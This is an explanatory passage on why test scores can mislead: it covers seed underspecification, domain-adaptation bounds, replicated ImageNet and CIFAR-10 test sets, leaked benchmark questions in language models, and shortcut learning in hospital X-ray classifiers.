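If the original test set can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one, repeated training runs might produce different rules with the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this in several fields. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the original collection process.

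In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Their accuracies were almost the same on the original test set but varied much more on *stress tests*, which are test sets designed to probe a particular weakness, such as difficulty with pixelated photographs.

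Several models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina also did equally well on the original test but differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training set. Copies of the language model BERT trained on natural language inference differed more too when D'Amour and colleagues gave them sentence pairs in which familiar cues pointed to the wrong label. The researchers found the same problem in simple models that predict a trait from genetic markers, so it is not limited to neural networks.

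A lower average score on a stress test could mean only that the test is harder. But difficulty can't explain why the copies score differently on the same test. They must have learned different rules, and the original score wouldn't help a developer choose the copy that works best elsewhere.

However, agreement between copies does not rule out a shortcut. When the tank's shape is readable only 85% of the time, the sky is unambiguously the better predictor in the original data, so every well-trained copy should rely on it. D'Amour and colleagues treat this mismatch between training and use as a separate problem from underspecification. Training several copies can show that the original test does not determine which rule a model learns, but detecting a shortcut that all the copies share requires a different test.

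Larger models may vary less between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. After an earlier period of divergence, the larger models became more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones did not. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on frequent ones, which is a reason for caution because conflicting examples are also rare. Fehlauer and colleagues did not run stress tests, so their results don't show whether larger models also agree on which shortcuts to take.

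### What theory can promise about the second process

It would be convenient to calculate a limit on the risk under B without labelling any examples from B. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, came close. For every model h in a class H of models, such as all linear classifiers, they proved that

R<sub>B</sub>(h) ≤ R<sub>A</sub>(h) + ½d(A, B) + λ

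The *divergence* d(A, B) is based on how often two models in H disagree. Each pair disagrees on some share of examples under A and some share under B, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error, R<sub>A</sub> plus R<sub>B</sub>, that any single model in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. First, the error of h under B is at most the error of h* under B plus the share of B on which h and h* disagree. Second, that share is at most ½d(A, B) larger than the share of A on which they disagree. Third, they can disagree under A only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share of A on which they disagree is at most R<sub>A</sub>(h) + R<sub>A</sub>(h*). Combining the three inequalities gives the bound.

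The tank example shows that the bound can be tight, and why it rarely is. If shape is always right, the sky rule and the shape rule disagree on 2% of A and 50% of B, so ½d(A, B) is 0.48, and λ is 0. For the sky rule, the bound is 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.50, which is exactly its true risk under B. For the shape rule, the bound is 0.48, although its true risk under B is 0. The divergence depends only on the two processes and the class of models, so it can't show which rule a particular model has learned.

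If shape is right only 85% of the time, the bound is worse. ½d(A, B) is then 0.336 and λ is 0.30, so the bound on the error rate is 0.656 for the sky rule and 0.786 for the shape rule. Both values are higher than the error rate from guessing, and they put the two rules in the wrong order.

Neural networks add to the difficulty because they are a rich class of models. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a richer class tends to reduce λ but increase the divergence, since it almost always includes some pair of models that behave very differently on the two sources. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell unlabelled examples from A and B apart. If its error rate is e on each source, half the divergence is about 1 − 2e, so the guarantee weakens as the sources become easier to tell apart.

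Source signatures are therefore enough to make the bound uninformative, even when they don't reduce a classifier's accuracy. If the two sources were Saleknia and Sabokrou's original and enlarged photographs, which a network told apart 95% of the time, half the divergence would be about 0.9 for a class of models that could do the same. The bound would then allow almost any error rate, although a good classifier might do equally well on both sources.

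Later work improves on parts of this. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) shows that the original bound can become meaningless even at moderate error rates, and derives an alternative with fewer error terms. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) reduces the divergence considerably by leaving out models that training would never reach. But λ depends on the correct labels under B, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that nobody can estimate a similar term in a related bound without labels from the second source. A developer who has a labelled random sample from B hardly needs the bound, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to R<sub>B</sub> directly, with a margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 examples.

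### Could the original test set do the job after all?

Unless the confounding is complete, the original test set already contains some evidence of the shortcut. In the tank problem, the sky is misleading in about 20 of the 1,000 original examples. A developer could score those separately without collecting new data.

This is *scoring by subgroup*. The developer sorts the test examples by label and by the value of a suspected cue, then reports the accuracy for each group. The sky rule scores 100% on two of the four groups here and 0% on the other two. The shape rule scores about the same on all four, even if it is right only 85% of the time. Subgroup scores would therefore reverse the overall score's misleading ranking. D'Amour and colleagues scored models that identify skin conditions separately for each skin type, and models that were equally accurate overall differed more on particular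 skin types. Some extra spread is expected because averages over small groups are noisier, but the overall score had hidden real differences in who would get a wrong answer.

The method works only if conflicting examples exist, and the fake-news corpus has none. If they are rare, a small test set can miss them. When 2% of examples conflict, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Yi and colleagues also state that their measure of reliance on a shortcut needs at least one example of every combination of label and cue. The measure's error depends on the size of the smallest group. With 20 conflicting examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 30 percentage points on the accuracy for that group, compared with 6 points for the 500 conflicting examples in a sample of 1,000 from B. Twenty examples are enough to distinguish a model that always follows the sky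 from one that never does, but not to measure partial reliance.

Someone also has to label the cue, which requires suspecting it first. Weather is easy to label once somebody has thought of it, but traces of resizing are harder, and a person looking at the pictures may never notice them. A developer can't label every possible cue either, because ten yes-or-no cues and two labels already make 2,048 groups, more than the number of examples in the test set.

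Reading through the model's mistakes takes less work and can also reveal a possible shortcut. If a model classifies photos by the sky, its 20 errors will all be tanks under blue skies or empty woods under grey ones, and a reader might spot the pattern. This method also depends on a cue that people can see. A second collection can break the link between a cue and the label even if nobody has identified the cue, as long as the new process doesn't create the same link.

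## Collecting a new test set by the original recipe

The most cautious way to get a second test set is to repeat the original collection process as exactly as possible, trying to change only the individual examples. Scores should then stay the same. If they drop, the drop is a baseline for every other kind of second test set, because it shows how far scores can fall without a new hospital, camera or kind of text.

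### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the most widely used photograph collections. One of them, CIFAR-10, has 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Its makers took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. They paid students to pick out images that fitted the classes, then checked the students' choices.

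Recht and colleagues repeated this in five steps:

1. They found every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images, noted its search term, and listed the 25 most common terms for each class. These terms matter, since the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber".
2. One author played the part of the students, looked at the old images for each term, and picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused ones.
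3. Another author played the part of the researchers and threw out unclear or doubtful images.
4. They drew 2,000 images at random, keeping the original proportions of search terms.
5. They replaced any image that nearly duplicated another new image or one in the old data.

They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

ImageNet's makers had searched the photo site Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to confirm what the pictures showed. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for other images uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to click on those that contained a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who clicked on it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the researchers could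 measure the distribution of selection frequencies in the original set. They then chose ten new images for each of 1,000 classes to match that distribution.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old CIFAR-10 test was also the best on the new one, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012, was 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The scores lie close to a straight line, a pattern now called accuracy on the line:

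CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above one, so a model that gained a point on the old test typically gained more than a point on the new one.

### Had years of reuse worn out the old tests?

The obvious possible cause was reuse of the original test sets. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that nobody adjusts a model in response to the test, and researchers had been doing that with both data sets for about ten years. They tried many designs and settings and kept whatever scored best, and part of the best model's lead in such a search is luck with those particular images. If 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent mistakes on 10,000 images, the luckiest will score about 91%. Repeatedly adjusting a model to its test results could inflate the score further.

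Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts. With A for the original process and B for its repetition, these are

gap = (score on the old test − accuracy under A) + (accuracy under A − accuracy under B) + (accuracy under B − score on the new test)

The first bracket is score inflation from reusing the test set, the second is any difference between the two collection processes, and the third is chance, which accounts for only about a percentage point in test sets of this size. A single model's scores can't separate the first two, but the scores of many models from different years can. The later, better models lost less accuracy on the new images. If reuse had inflated scores, these models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images, and the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy would be below one.

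The slope needs some care, though, because a harder test can produce a slope above one by itself. A model that gets nearly everything right has few images on which a small increase in difficulty matters. Recht and colleagues sketch a model of this, in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. If the difficulties are normally distributed and equally spread out in both sets, then

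Φ<sup>−1</sup>(new accuracy) = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(old accuracy) − d

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts an accuracy into standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), and d measures how much harder the new images are. The last column below gives the accuracy that this formula predicts with d = 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and d = 0.35 for ImageNet, values chosen to fit the results.

| Data set and model | Old test | New test | Gap | Predicted by a fixed rise in difficulty |
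|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 73.0% |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 72.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 66.7% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 42.6% |

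So the steep CIFAR-10 line doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are more robust. But it is still evidence against wear from reusing the old test set, because one value of d fits both the latest network and random features, the best approach on CIFAR-10 before convolutional networks took over. If tuning to the old test set had mattered much, the latest network should have needed a larger d. Reuse may still have inflated every score by a similar amount, as Recht and colleagues accept. Ruling that out would require a test set that was split off at random at the start and kept hidden.

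Recht and colleagues checked several other explanations on CIFAR-10. About 8% of the old test images nearly duplicate training images, but this explains less than one point of the gap for a typical network. Retuning a VGG network's settings raised its score on the new test only from 85.3% to 85.8%. A similar network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on five other random splits of the old data but 84.9% on the new test, so more random splits would not have predicted the drop.

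The new images also weren't obviously different from the old ones. Networks trained to tell the two sets apart were right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for the models, and on average they did 0.8 points better on the new ones. The experiment included only 115 new images, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the new images were harder for people.

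### How noisy measurements made the new ImageNet harder

The way images were selected changed the average ImageNet score by about 14 points, roughly the whole range between the worst and best convolutional networks published after AlexNet. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test from the same pool of Flickr images, and removed wrong labels from all three by hand. On the version that matched how often workers had selected the original images, models scored an average of 11.8 points lower than on the old test. They scored 3.2 points lower on a version with only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on the images workers had selected most often.

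The matched version had an average selection frequency of 73%, slightly above the 71% for the original images, so it should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had gone wrong because ten workers give only a rough measurement of selection frequency.

A coin example illustrates their explanation. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and another contains ordinary coins. Someone wants ordinary coins that match the trick ones, so they flip every coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time. About one ordinary coin in 1,024 will pass. The two sets now have identical records, but on further flips the ordinary coins will land heads only about half the time.

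The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so most were easy to recognise. The Flickr pool was unfiltered and had more doubtful images. If seven out of ten workers selected an image from each source, the Flickr image's measured frequency was more likely to be above its true frequency by chance, and the ImageNet image's below. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produced a new set with lower true frequencies than the original.

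Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With n workers per image, the new set is a mixture:

share that matches the original = n / (n + α + β)

share that looks like the unfiltered pool = (α + β) / (n + α + β)

If α and β are both 2, ten workers leave 29% of the new set looking like the unfiltered pool, and 40 workers leave 9%. No finite number of workers reduces this share to zero.

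To see how much this mattered, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image, mixed in the same grids. The old images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the researchers paid more and screened the workers. But the new images had gone from 2 points ahead of the old ones to about 5 points behind. The bias also appears in Recht and colleagues' data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

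They then reweighted the new images to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. Reweighting with the uncorrected measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise, and two statistical methods for correcting it gave gaps of 4.6 and 3.6 points. By the lower estimate, plus or minus 1.5 points, harder images account for about 8 of the 11.7 points. The slope for their selection of models also fell from 1.13 to 1.01, which removes the extra gain for better models but still gives no sign of diminishing returns from reuse.

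The remaining 3.6 points may also reflect how the images were selected rather than a failure of the models. Two groups of workers, years apart, approved the original ImageNet images, but only the later group approved the new ones, and its idea of a "throne" may have differed slightly from the earlier group's. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because nobody used selection frequencies to build its new test set.

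### Leaked questions and the GSM1k test

With language models, the usual suspicion is that the training data contained the test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this can happen. Developers may collect the benchmark's files from the web, or collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. They may also fine-tune a model on exercises that resemble the benchmark, or deliberately train it on test questions to raise its score.

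If test examples leak into the training data, a model can get them right by memorising them, which is a different problem from learning a shortcut. New questions written to the same recipe are a good check for this, because the model can't have memorised answers to questions that didn't exist when it was trained.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test set modeled on GSM8k, a public set of arithmetic word problems. Human annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Because language models make more mistakes with large numbers, they also discarded problems until the answers were about as large as in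 GSM8k. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the new problems were as difficult as the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

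Some models, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Harder problems would lower most models' scores, as happened with ImageNet, whereas a leak affects only models that saw the questions. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k test questions also tended to drop more, though this explained only about a third of the variation (Spearman's r<sup>2</sup> = 0.36). Even the affected models could do arithmetic, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

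In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) went further by requiring a new test to pass four checks. Models that predate the old test must do equally well on both, and a trained classifier, a comparison of sentence meanings, and human judges must each fail to distinguish old questions from new. The team rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that some of 20 models had scored as much as 16 points too high on the public version. Their difficulty check could miss a somewhat harder set of new questions, because the difference between the sets had a margin of error of 7 or 8 points for two of the three older models.

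### Newer copies and revisions

The ImageNet lesson applies almost exactly to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark for which Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8k questions and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that the models don't really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of those models, using an analysis that didn't treat the 50 versions of a question as independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for that, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

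The evidence that older benchmarks leak more is also weak. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares scores on original questions with scores on paraphrases. More models tended to do better with the original wording on older benchmarks, but the correlation (−0.33) was not significant.

Evidence of leaks in particular recent models is much stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. After answering a test question, some of them wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these were in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8k and 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of the problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8% of GSM8k and 9% of HumanEval.

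When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction underestimates any model that could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Fresh questions would give a fairer estimate, but collecting them takes far more work.

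The same paper includes tests of coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks by themselves. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. On the altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops don't prove a leak, because the altered tasks may be harder.

Kimi's answers on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, are more suspicious. One task asks for a four-part harmony but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. It could have guessed them, since choirs have conventional ranges. But while solving tasks normally, the model stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

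Many new editions of benchmarks are meant to differ from the originals. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores on both the old and new editions of its coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the old edition to 45.5% on the new one, and SWE-2's fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. But Cognition deliberately made the new tasks larger and the grading stricter, so we can't tell from the scores how much of either drop comes from familiarity with the old tasks.

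### Why the same recipe keeps the shortcut

A replacement test set can also have the same faults as the original. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) attributed the company's decision to drop that coding benchmark to leaked tasks and faulty grading tests, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of such audits, along with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

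Shortcuts are even more likely to survive, because a careful copy repeats the choices that created them. In the tank example, the gap was proportional to the difference between A and B in how often the sky predicted the right answer. If the army again photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty woods on sunny ones, both the difference and the gap would be zero, even for a model that used only the sky. New photographs of boats from Flickr will still mostly show water, and new workers given SNLI's instructions would probably again use "sleeping" to write contradictions.

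The checks used to confirm that a new test set matches the original also make it less useful for finding shortcuts. Haimes and colleagues reject a new test if a classifier can distinguish it from the old one, which is sensible when looking for leaks. But a test that removed a strong accidental cue would probably fail that check. Networks could hardly distinguish old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, which suggests that most of the accidental cues in the old images are also in the new ones.

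The baseline also makes moderate gaps elsewhere harder to interpret. When researchers tried to keep everything the same, ImageNet scores still fell by more than 11 points, mostly because of how many workers looked at each picture. A similar drop at a new hospital could come from a shortcut or from a similarly mundane detail of how people chose the cases. A new collection process can expose a shortcut only if it differs from the original at the step that introduced the accidental cue. For ObjectNet, for example, people photographed household objects in unusual positions and rooms.

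## Testing X-ray models at hospitals that supplied no training data

Almost every step of the collection process changes at another hospital. The scanners are different, and so are the patients, the staff who position them, and the radiologists whose reports become the labels. A model's score can therefore fall for reasons other than a shortcut, so the most useful studies also find out why it fell. Medical papers usually call the original test "internal" and the test at a new hospital "external".

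### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported what they believed was the first test of whether neural networks that read X-rays still work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

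The share of X-rays labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Zech and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. And the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

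The networks had these AUCs:

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The AUC fell in all five of the table's comparisons between an original test and a test at a hospital that supplied no training data. The drop was statistically significant in only three: from NIH to Mount Sinai, from Mount Sinai to NIH, and from the pooled test to Indiana. The other two comparisons also used Indiana, which had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The NIH model's true AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

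In the last row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but on each hospital separately it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. Its higher pooled score must therefore come from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

A rough calculation from the sizes of the test sets shows that in about 73% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these right. It gets the opposite kind of pair wrong, but those make up only 2%, and it has to guess on the 25% of pairs in which both images come from the same hospital:

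AUC from the hospital alone ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, and it scored 0.861 without using the images. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked nearly all the mixed pairs correctly.

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can tell hospitals apart. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty.

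A model can also learn shortcuts when it is tested and used at a single hospital. One network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, without error on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

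Despite its large gap, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. This may be luck, since there were so few cases, but more varied training data could also have helped. The gap shows that the pooled score was far too optimistic, but not that a developer should have chosen one of the other networks.

### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

Indiana differs from the other two systems in many ways, so the drop there doesn't prove that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues tested this with an experiment that changed only how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia:

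1. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai.
2. They kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5% in every group, and made it equal for men and women.
3. They varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals, from nearly all at NIH to nearly all at Mount Sinai.
4. They trained a network on each group, then tested it on new patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images.

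The third column below gives the AUC of a rule whose only input is the hospital, calculated from the proportions in each group.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Original test | Indiana | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.17 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.21 |
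| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.26 |

When the training hospitals had equal shares of pneumonia cases, the AUC in Indiana was almost the same as at those hospitals, so Indiana's different scanners and patients were not enough to lower it noticeably. When the shares were unequal, the AUC at the training hospitals rose by as much as 0.16 but the AUC in Indiana did not rise with it, and all four gaps between the two were significant. Zech and colleagues had changed only the link between hospital and disease, so that link must have caused the difference.

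The experiment shows less clearly whether the shortcut made the networks worse at recognising pneumonia. The Indiana scores look lower for the unbalanced groups, but the margins of error are wide. The lowest score, 0.641, could plausibly be as high as 0.730, and the highest, 0.732, could be as low as 0.645.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods for discouraging shortcuts, using tasks such as detecting fluid around the lungs when the patient's sex predicts the answer. How much the models relied on the shortcut depended on how strong the confounding was in the training data. The best results came from combining two methods, repeating examples of the rarer combinations of sex and disease to weaken the link between them, and training the network to keep information about disease and sex in separate parts of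 its internal representation. But repeating rare combinations works only if the data contains some, and the first collections of COVID-19 X-rays often had none.

### COVID-19 models with a separate source for each class

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so the source of an image completely predicted its label. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) lists more than ten studies whose comparison images came from children aged one to five, although the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A model could have done well in those studies by using the size of the rib cage.

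DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of model to see what it learned. Their first data set imitated the ones developers were using. It combined 408 COVID-19 images from websites and figures in scientific papers with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH hospital in Zech's study. The second was meant to be fairer, since both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team published them.

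Networks trained on the first data set did very well on held-back images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance (presumably measured as AUC above 0.5) on the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish data and tested them on the first data set. They expected better results, but the networks again scored high on held-back images from the data set they were trained on and much lower on images from the other.

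#### Ruling out other explanations

DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than a shortcut could explain the drop in performance at new hospitals. Simpler models had about the same drop, so the size of the network didn't cause it.

A more serious possibility was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two data sets. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of the disease, because authors choose them to illustrate it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with normal-looking lungs. A model that had learned only genuine signs would miss such patients. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap remained, and they concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation.

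Saliency maps then suggested which cues the networks were using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows that authors had added to published figures, the edges of the image, and the patient's shoulders.

To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. The positive image's marker raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The negative image's marker lowered the log-odds for the positive image by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. In another image, moving the shoulders to the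 top corners, where they tended to be in COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

These large effects come from single examples, so they don't measure how much the markers mattered on average. The networks may also have used real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to redraw negative images to pass for positive ones, and positive images to pass for negative ones. The original networks usually classified the redrawn images as intended. The redrawing changed markers and borders, but it also changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of COVID-19.

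#### Same region or same hospitals?

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by cropping each image to the lungs and avoiding pictures copied from papers. They trained one network to distinguish German COVID-19 patients from American pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the cues the network relied on were probably associated with the opposite diagnosis in the images from other sources. A second network, trained on images of both classes from the Valencia region, had an AUC of 0.96 on new images from the same source and 0.63 on images from other sources.

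Taking both classes from one region helped a little, but the classes still came from different collections. The Valencia images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital before the pandemic, whereas the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals during it. Scanners and image processing could easily have changed in between.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared a model trained on COVIDx, a public collection assembled for an early COVID-19 detector, with one trained at Henry Ford Health, an American hospital system. At Henry Ford, the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same eight months. The two training sets were similar in size. The AUCs were:

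| Training data | Original test | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (many institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who relied on the original scores would have picked the COVIDx model, which did much worse everywhere else. The perfect score should have been a warning. An AUC of 0.78 is probably closer to how well a model can detect COVID-19 from an X-ray.

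Zhang and colleagues also looked for particular shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 X-rays of healthy chests, changed the contrast or sharpness of half of them, and trained networks to tell the altered images from the rest. Because all the chests were healthy, the networks could learn only about contrast or sharpness. On COVIDx, they still separated patients with and without COVID-19, with AUCs of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three outside test sets in the table, their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Contrast and sharpness affect the whole image, so cropping to the lungs isn't enough to remove these cues, though the experiment doesn't prove that a diagnostic model would use them.

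In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study supply both positive and negative cases. The Henry Ford results support this, and they also support taking the cases from the same period.

### Shortcuts that also work at the new hospital

A model can pass an external test and still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex in one of their data sets and still recognise it in the other. If men were more likely than women to test positive in both, a model that used the patient's sex would score higher in both. The networks could also recognise the direction of the X-ray in both data sets. Staff usually take X-rays from back to front, but often from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. Patients' positions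 differed between the classes in similar ways in the two data sets, so a model that used the direction could also score higher in both.

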